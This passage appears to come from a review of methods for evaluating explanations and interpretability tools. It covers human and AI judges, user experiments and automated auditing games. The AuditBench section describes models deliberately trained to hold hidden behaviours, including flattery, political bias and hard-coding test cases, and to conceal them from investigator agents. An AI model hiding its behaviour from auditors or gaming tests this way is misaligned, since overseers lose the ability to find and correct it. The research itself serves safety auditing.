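Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings and choices using the same items and the same criterion. The items were answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. People rated individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, said which of two answers was better or whether they were equal. Both sets of instructions named accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as the qualities to judge. Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 for answer 1 and a 4 for answer 2 counted as a preference for answer 1, and checked these against the direct comparisons. The table gives the results for 500 pairs.

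| Ratings imply | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 is better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 is better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Human ratings and choices disagreed on about 59% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's disagreed on 58% of the 42,000 pairs it judged. In most of the human disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other did not. The two formats favored opposite items in only 14.2% of pairs.

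People also disagree with one another when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth person's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time. The two calculations are not perfectly comparable, but they suggest that changing the format caused no more disagreement than changing the person. This is not very reassuring about either format. Ratings and comparisons matched exactly on 40.6% of pairs, and they would have matched on 33% if they had been unrelated but had the same overall proportions.

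The pairs with inconsistent results tended to be close ones, where a small change in what people pay attention to can change the result. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people rating the answers gave the dense one a low score because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions.

Disagreements like this can affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. Human judges then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Without selection, Alpaca's answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting with the ratings-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and selecting with the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were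 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. With 553 questions, a 6-point difference between two win rates is only borderline evidence of a real difference, and a 0.7-point difference is no evidence of one, though GPT-3.5 produced a similar pattern as a judge. Even the best of these systems lost more often than it won.

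### Differences that should not count

When comparisons and ratings disagree, one reason may be that style affects one format more than the other. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When they rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order changed in only about 9% of cases.

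A judge who gave every answer a 5 would never switch, so a low rate of switching does not by itself show that a judge is good. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which each question came with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only the rules. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the judges gave them the same rating 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing the two answers, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, much like the consumers who preferred one of two identical chips.

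When one answer broke the rules, judges could usually identify the better answer in either format. Making the worse answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but had little effect on ratings. So the small effect on ratings was not simply due to their being too coarse to separate the answers. Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a small leaderboard more assertive, and those models climbed well up the comparison-based rankings.

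In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that judge the quality of recorded speech. They played the judges two copies of the same clip, identical except that one was 6 decibels louder, which doubles the amplitude. All five judges that could compare clips tended to prefer the louder copy, with an average win rate of 58%. The ratings mostly didn't show this preference. For example, a judge called SQ-LLM gave the two copies identical scores but preferred the louder one 59% of the time.

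In comparisons, the judges also preferred a wordier version of a sentence to a concise one with the same meaning 71% of the time, while human listeners did so only 55% of the time. A judge called UniSRM gave most clips the same score after Huo and colleagues added a second of silence at each end, but in comparisons it chose the clip with silence only 7% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, scored the clips with added silence about half a point higher on a ten-point scale but showed no preference in comparisons. Ratings can therefore contain a bias that doesn't appear in comparisons, even if the reverse is more common.

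The judges' written reasons were little help in finding these biases. Fewer than 1% of UniSRM's explanations in the loudness test mentioned volume. Most were about naturalness and prosody, as they were for every other kind of clip.

Tripathi and colleagues regard the sensitivity of comparisons as a weakness, while Huo and colleagues see it as both useful and risky. The second view fits the evidence better, since a side-by-side comparison can expose a real omission as well as a difference in tone. A team comparing two versions of a tool could reduce the problem by making the explanations similar in length and tone, as long as the rewriting doesn't change what they claim. The team should also show each pair in both orders. When one of the speech judges expressed a preference between a wordy and a concise clip, it chose the second clip 92% of the time.

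### The case for comparisons

The strongest evidence in favour of comparisons comes from a study of Chinese paintings. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first studied reference paintings that illustrated each score, which made this a fair test of ratings. After two days of rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

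Zhao and colleagues turned each specialist's judgements into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here m is the number of specialists, n is the number of paintings, $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that painting i received and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if all the specialists agree perfectly, and close to 0 if their rankings have nothing in common, because the sums are then all similar. The average W was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. A single specialist's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the whole panel's ranking, compared with 0.79 for a single specialist's ratings.

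One reason is that people use rating scales differently. Even with the reference paintings available, the average score each specialist gave ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. Comparisons remove these differences because raters don't have to decide what each score means.

Zhao and colleagues collected far more comparisons than ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs, but each specialist rated it only once for each quality. For a fairer test, they converted the ratings into implied choices on the same pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 29% when the choices came from ratings. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 0.37 and 0.31. Comparisons still produced more agreement, but the adjustment narrowed the gap. Some of the remaining advantage may come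 from familiarity, since everyone made the comparisons last.

Comparisons can also detect smaller differences than ratings can. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the Summary prompt averaged a rating of 4.31 with GPT-3.5, and the prompt with brackets and a list averaged 4.20. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. But judges picked Summary as the best 78 times and the other prompt 49 times, a split that would be unusual (p of about 0.01) if the descriptions were equally good. As with the cashews, the choices gave stronger evidence of a difference than the ratings did.

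There is also an argument from principle for comparisons. Wang and Deng (2026), in *DashArena*, tested how well AI models build interactive dashboards for exploring data. They decided against scores because a score would have to mean the same thing across datasets, levels of difficulty, and designs that are good in different ways. In a comparison, both dashboards are for the same task, so the judge doesn't need such a scale. The same reasoning applies to explanations. A vague description may be the best anyone can do for one neuron and a poor effort for another, and a judge who compares two descriptions of the same neuron doesn't have to know which is the case.

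Whether comparing is faster than rating depends on the number of items. The painting specialists typically spent 21 to 28 seconds comparing a pair and 12 to 46 seconds rating a single painting. A team with two versions of a tool can replace two ratings with one comparison, so comparing is probably faster. With 50 paintings in each group, the specialists spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings, even though Zhao and colleagues used only half of the possible pairs.

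These judges' preferences were rarely circular. Depending on the specialist, 0.1% to 4.5% of sets of three paintings violated transitivity. AI judges may be less consistent. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models on chatbot answers and found violations in 8% to 11% of cases.

All of this makes comparisons a very good choice for deciding which of two explanations is better on a criterion that judges can assess. But even in the painting study, comparisons could not completely replace ratings. Zhao and colleagues wanted scores from 1 to 5, which comparisons don't provide, so they had to connect the ranking to the scale using a few paintings whose ratings the specialists largely agreed on. Two statistical methods applied to the same comparisons gave scores that differed by an average of 0.28 points without those paintings and 0.16 with them.

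### What the judges could not see

High agreement shows that judges are responding to the same thing, but it may not be what we want to measure. Like the AI judges, the 15 human listeners in the speech study preferred the louder clip, choosing it 61% of the time, even though the difference in loudness had nothing to do with the quality of the speech.

Wang and Deng's comparison of dashboards built by seven AI models shows that a ranking can leave out how often the dashboards work. An AI judge compared the dashboards using screenshots and a record of a browser running a demonstration written by the model that built each one. GLM-5.2 ranked second, but only 54% of its dashboards loaded properly and completed their own demonstration without errors. The figure was 73% for Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked lower, and about the same for GPT-5.5, which ranked first.

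Wang and Deng inspected 30 dashboards that had passed the browser checks and found defects in 21, including one that reported a false value because it treated missing data as zero. Users can't tell from a high rank how often such defects occur. These were found only because someone ran the dashboards and inspected them.

Neither of the studies that collected choices and ratings of neuron descriptions asked people to use the descriptions for a task. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Bai and colleagues used Describe-and-Dissect to decide which neurons to remove from a network that identifies land cover in aerial photographs. They removed neurons whose descriptions didn't resemble those of any other neuron. Removing 59% of the neurons in one layer this way raised the network's accuracy from 71.6% to 72.0%, while removing neurons at random lowered it to 70.0%. Bai and colleagues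 call this 2-point advantage over random removal fairly minor. They didn't repeat the experiment with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, so nobody knows whether Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions, which workers chose more than twice as often, are any better for this purpose.

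## Experiments with people who use explanations

Preferences are a good guide to usefulness only if people do better with the explanations they prefer. Researchers can test this only by measuring both preference and performance in the same study, and many measure only preference. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare ways of explaining neural networks that classified images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred explanations made up of examples, except when the network judged the sentiment of a text, where they preferred LIME, which marks the words that mattered most. The study doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped them do a task. According to the meta-review on the paper's NeurIPS page, one reviewer objected that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem. The problem is better posed when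 researchers give people a task to do with the explanations and check their answers.

Most experiments with people who use explanations date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's tools. Their findings about people are probably less outdated.

### Preferences that change with the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments with either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

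In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task that stands in for the job people would really use the AI for. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing, and most preferred the similar meals. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Most of the 65 who saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists.

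| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), so people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the explanations that most of them preferred. This made little difference overall, because the AI was usually right. Weighting the last two rows by how often each case came up gives about 74% for the similar meals and 73% for the lists. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been about 71% and 65%.

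People who saw explanations decided correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations and 46% for those without the AI. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. To beat that, people had to catch the AI's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making their own decisions could skip that effort. When they asked 11 people to think aloud as they made their own decisions, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the proxy task. Eleven people are too few to be sure, but talking through a decision may by itself change which explanation people prefer.

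### Ratings and correct predictions

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict what a model will do, and they call a model simulatable if people can predict its behavior. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. An AI model can take the person's place, but it may bypass the explanations, a risk mentioned in the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

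Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave both tests to 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and another whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before seeing the explanations, the students predicted an average of 63% of outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the model "thought what it did".

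| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Gain, reviews (points) | Rating, incomes | Gain, incomes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most important inputs | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that predicts the output | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototype: a similar known case | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary: edits that change the output | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
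| All four combined | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

Only LIME's gain for incomes is clearly different from zero, and it could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, prototypes also improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points. They made 20 comparisons, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance. The combined explanations got the second-highest rating for incomes but barely improved predictions.

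Students were not clearly more likely to be right with explanations they had rated higher. For reviews, the estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was between a loss of 2.9 points of accuracy and a gain of 5.2, and the range for incomes was similar. Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated. If every step on the scale added 5 points, which is within the range for reviews, students would be about 30 points more accurate with explanations they rated 7 than with those they rated 1. For incomes, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain. The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful relationship between ratings and performance, but a team that wants to rely on ratings would have to show that it exists.

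### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers on 950 crowd workers, 50 in each study. Many of the studies used photographs of birds and left out the species names, so people had to rely on the explanations.

GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of the photograph that count towards a prediction. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph to small patches of earlier ones, and ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another they saw four predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. These are the results for birds:

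| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Difference (points) | Picked the correct one of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The study had no group without explanations, since those people would have had no basis for judging the predictions. It therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from a general tendency to agree.

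Kim and colleagues summarise accuracy on the four-option task as 40%. When the model had made a mistake, accuracy fell to 26% with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet. The table also shows that the same tools can rank differently on two tests with known answers. GradCAM was the best method for picking among four predictions when the model was right, but it hardly helped people judge whether a single prediction was correct.

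The participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one, such as driving. It's reasonable to want to inspect a model's reasons when mistakes are dangerous, but these explanations would have given them little help in spotting mistakes. Some may have begun to suspect this, because the participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good.

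### Placebo explanations

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 crowd workers explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. Each worker had to choose the model that would be more accurate in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the researchers knew the right answer. Workers who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

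The explanations were bar charts of how much each input mattered. Some workers saw bars with random values, while others saw values from ridge or lasso regression, which are simple models often considered easy to interpret, or from SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The data came in two versions, and the "sparse" version had eight additional inputs.

| Explanation | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
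|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People may have chosen correctly 60% of the time with random numbers because the screen also showed each model's error on the example. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with no other useful information picked the model with the smaller error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. The better model had the smaller error in 5 of the 10 dense examples and 6 of the 10 sparse ones, so people choosing this way would be correct 50% and 60% of the time, almost exactly the results for random numbers.

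On the sparse data, SHAP's 69.5% is 19.5 points better than guessing but only about 9 points better than a placebo. Workers who saw ridge regression's weights did worse than those who saw random numbers. A team that compared its tool only with chance would have missed both facts.

Dinu and colleagues didn't ask people which explanations they liked. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, measured both performance and satisfaction, using chess. About 100 crowd workers solved practice puzzles with an AI agent that recommended moves, followed by test puzzles on their own. One group got no explanations. Another got "placebic" ones with no new information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got "actionable" explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The score for a puzzle rewarded both accuracy and speed:

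$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

The average test score was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with placebic ones. For someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant (p = 0.024). But the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the agent, or in how well they thought the agent explained its moves, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in learning.

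The actionable group did not do significantly better than the group without explanations, so it isn't clear that even the good explanations helped. Only 96 people answered the survey, so it may have missed real differences in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes, which could have favoured one group. And they wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment is more about teaching chess than showing how a model works.

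### Forced choices with a correct answer

Other experiments use forced choices with a correct answer, a method from psychophysics, so they measure accuracy, with chance at 50%, rather than win rates.

Researchers used this method to study feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that show what a unit in an image classifier responds to. A program starts with random noise and keeps changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images help people. Ten participants looked at reference images for a unit and then decided which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either synthetic or ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly or weakly.

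Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualizations, compared with close to 50% with no reference images. But they were right 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap between photographs and visualizations was larger, at 91% to 72%. Feature visualizations therefore look very useful compared with no images, but they are less useful than photographs that anyone can find by running a collection of images through the model.

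In this experiment, people's confidence agreed with their performance. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Their ratings of the synthetic images varied widely, and the average fell between intuitive and unintuitive.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller apparent benefit with a harder test. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose which copy would activate the unit more. Each condition had 50 crowd workers. Those with feature visualizations got 67% right, and those with other kinds of reference images did about as well. People with no reference images got 60%, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background.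 The visualizations therefore improved accuracy by only about 7 points, even though 67% is 17 points above chance.

Vision models had become much more accurate by 2023, and *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether they had also become easier to understand. It repeated the original kind of test on nine models, with at least 63 crowd workers for each. With photographs as references, workers were about 80% accurate for all nine models, and they did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, which Borowski and colleagues had used. For every model, workers were also more accurate with photographs than with feature visualizations.

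That 80% depends heavily on which photographs people have to choose between. In the main experiment, people chose between the photographs that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it was close to chance. Chance level provides a baseline, but an accuracy of 80% still means little unless readers also know how hard the test was.

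### Newer models and a hidden baseline

The bottom of the scale was also less certain than it seemed, because people in the test on nine models could find the right answer by elimination, without understanding what the unit responds to. They saw photographs that activated the unit weakly as well as strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which give little information about the unit. People still got 60.0% right for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, instead of the expected 50%.

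In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, so the order reverses. That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction. We could instead calculate how much of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score people covered:

$$\frac{83 - 60.0}{100 - 60.0} \approx 0.58, \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} \approx 0.57$$

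By this measure the two models are tied. Either way, the original 3-point lead is not good evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

Colin and colleagues then used two other tasks to compare features from six newer models. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features and showed people where each one was active in nine photographs, along with a synthetic image. In the first task, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis included 377 people. Agreement in the table is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

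| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

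The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. All four did worse than ViT-B, a model of similar size trained with older methods, on both the location score and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though it came last on both measures. But the differences in confidence are small, and ViT-B, which had the best scores, had the second-highest confidence. Six models are also too few to show how confidence and performance are related in general, or to support the paper's claim that a model's capability doesn't predict how interpretable it is.

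The location score is meant to put every model on a common scale. If p is the share of the image with lower activation than the place where someone clicked, and m is the share with lower activation than the image's average, then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - m}{1 - m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table gives this score multiplied by 100. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a place with average activation. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of the image with below-average activation. If that fraction is 70%, the average is 0.40. The baseline therefore still varies between features, and is lowest for those active only in a small area. The paper also found that people did better with models whose features were concentrated in small areas, and the lower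 baseline makes it unlikely that the scoring caused this.

### Unused tools and tools that people trust too much

A developer could reply that it also matters whether people like a tool, because it can't help those who don't use it. Suppose 20% of engineers use a tool that raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, while 80% use a more pleasant tool that raises it by 4. The average gain across all engineers is 2 points for the first tool and 3.2 for the second. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI's explanations, and recommend measuring both alongside performance.

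This argument assumes that the popular tool helps its users at least a little. If it misleads them and lowers their success rate by 3 points, and 80% of engineers use it, the team's average success rate falls by 2.4 points. Making the tool more attractive would lower the average further.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found both neglect of the tools and excessive trust in them among 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalized additive model, which shows the effect of each input in its own chart. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a suspicious spike in the charts. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.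 One saw the spike at 38 and was not sure why it was there, but concluded that it "makes sense". Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two others made little use of theirs because it explained less than they had expected, which supports the developer's reply.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable but did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Only 18% of all participants rated its readiness low. Neither study included a group without a tool, so the results show misplaced confidence but not whether people would have done better without one.

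Another reply is that laboratory tasks underestimate what experts can do with a tool. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setting was far from real use, and that bird experts would have been better judges of the bird explanations. Hase and Bansal's students could not look back at the examples while making forward predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. By contrast, an engineer who has used a tool for months can look things up and knows when to doubt it.

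The evidence that experts do better is mixed. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people who knew about image classifiers did no better than people who didn't. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model after seeing nonsensical charts. Laboratory tasks can make a tool look better than it is. For example, Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to give people the best chance to succeed.

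The team with two versions of an explanation tool could address both replies by testing its own engineers on the kinds of faults they normally look for. It could let them decide whether to open the tool, and record how often they do. It should also include some explanations it knows to be wrong and count those cases separately, because an average over mostly correct explanations can hide how often engineers believe a false one.

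## Automated tests of whether a tool improves a task

An AI agent can repeat a test hundreds of times, starting afresh each time. Tests with engineers are slower, and an engineer who has learned what is wrong with a model can't search for it again. In one common design, the auditing game, researchers train a target model to have a hidden behaviour. An investigator agent that doesn't know the behaviour then questions the model and tries to identify the behaviour. Researchers run the agent with and without an interpretability tool, and the difference in success rates is the tool's uplift.

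### Searching for planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

The four models with the same behaviour differ in their training. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from 40,000 synthetic documents about invented evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to hide it. A milder method trained them on example replies that revealed nothing, while a stronger one, called KTO, also penalised admissions.

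The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and change the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 conditions it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. The run counted as a success if another model judged that any guess matched the hidden behaviour. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

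Black-box tools use only the target model's input and output text. Text completion, for example, removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text, where it may reveal things it hides as an assistant. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes what the user might say next. Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the investigator the results.

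| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is a white-box tool, meaning it reads or changes activations. It is meant to make the model more honest by adding a direction to its activations. The other four white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, a second kind of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. All five did worse overall than the three scaffolded black-box tools.

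### What a 17% gain amounts to

White-box tools did best on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the milder secrecy training. There the success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. We can describe this result in several ways:

$$46.9 - 40.2 = 6.7 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{6.7}{40.2} \approx 17\%, \qquad 100 - 46.9 = 53.1\%$$

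The absolute gain is 6.7 percentage points, the relative gain is 17%, and the investigator still failed in more than half of its runs. The relative gain depends on the starting rate. The same 6.7 points would be a 67% gain from 10%, but only a 7% gain from 90%. Someone who reads only that a tool "improved auditing by 17%" can't tell what the starting rate was or whether the tool is good enough to use. They also can't tell that scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, a gain about seven times as large.

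The tools' results varied around this average. Honesty steering lowered success on these models by 11 points, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. A single behaviour can also account for much of a tool's gain. One of the easiest models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Those 13 extra successes add 5.8 points to the oracle's average over the 224 runs on this type of model.

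In a successful run, the investigator may have listed nine wrong guesses along with the right one, so someone still has to work out which is right. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results also don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

The gain disappeared on harder models. With the milder secrecy training, white-box tools changed success by less than a point on models that had learned from conversations. With KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 points on models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 on those that had learned from conversations. Part of this contrast may arise because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 models, all with the milder training, and the results include runs on at least some of those models.

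### Evidence that investigators don't use

Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools with a test that needed less compute, in which a judge decided whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it did this part of the job for the investigator.

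In other runs the tool distracted the investigator. Petri, an automated auditor, had already held many conversations with each model, and the investigator could read summaries of the most suspicious ones. When the investigator read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. It found models that defer to users who are wrong more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but found models that care strongly about animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). Overall success fell to 30.9%. Honesty steering hurt performance more, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

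The investigator could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A judge who already knows the answer will see the connection much more easily than an investigator who has to think of it. More capable agents may close some of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, so a tool that failed with Haiku 4.5 is worth retesting with a stronger model.

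### Do more interpretable features steer better?

An interpretability score can also be a poor guide to usefulness in tasks other than auditing, such as steering. Researchers can steer a model by adding the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature to its activations. Adding the direction of a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and tested whether the more interpretable ones were also better for steering.

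The interpretability score was the average fidelity of the descriptions that a judge model wrote for the features. For steering, a judge gave each output 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and these combined into a score with a maximum of 2. Ninety autoencoders make 4,005 pairs. If C is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable autoencoder also steers better, and D is the number in which it steers worse, then without ties Kendall's rank coefficient is

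$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

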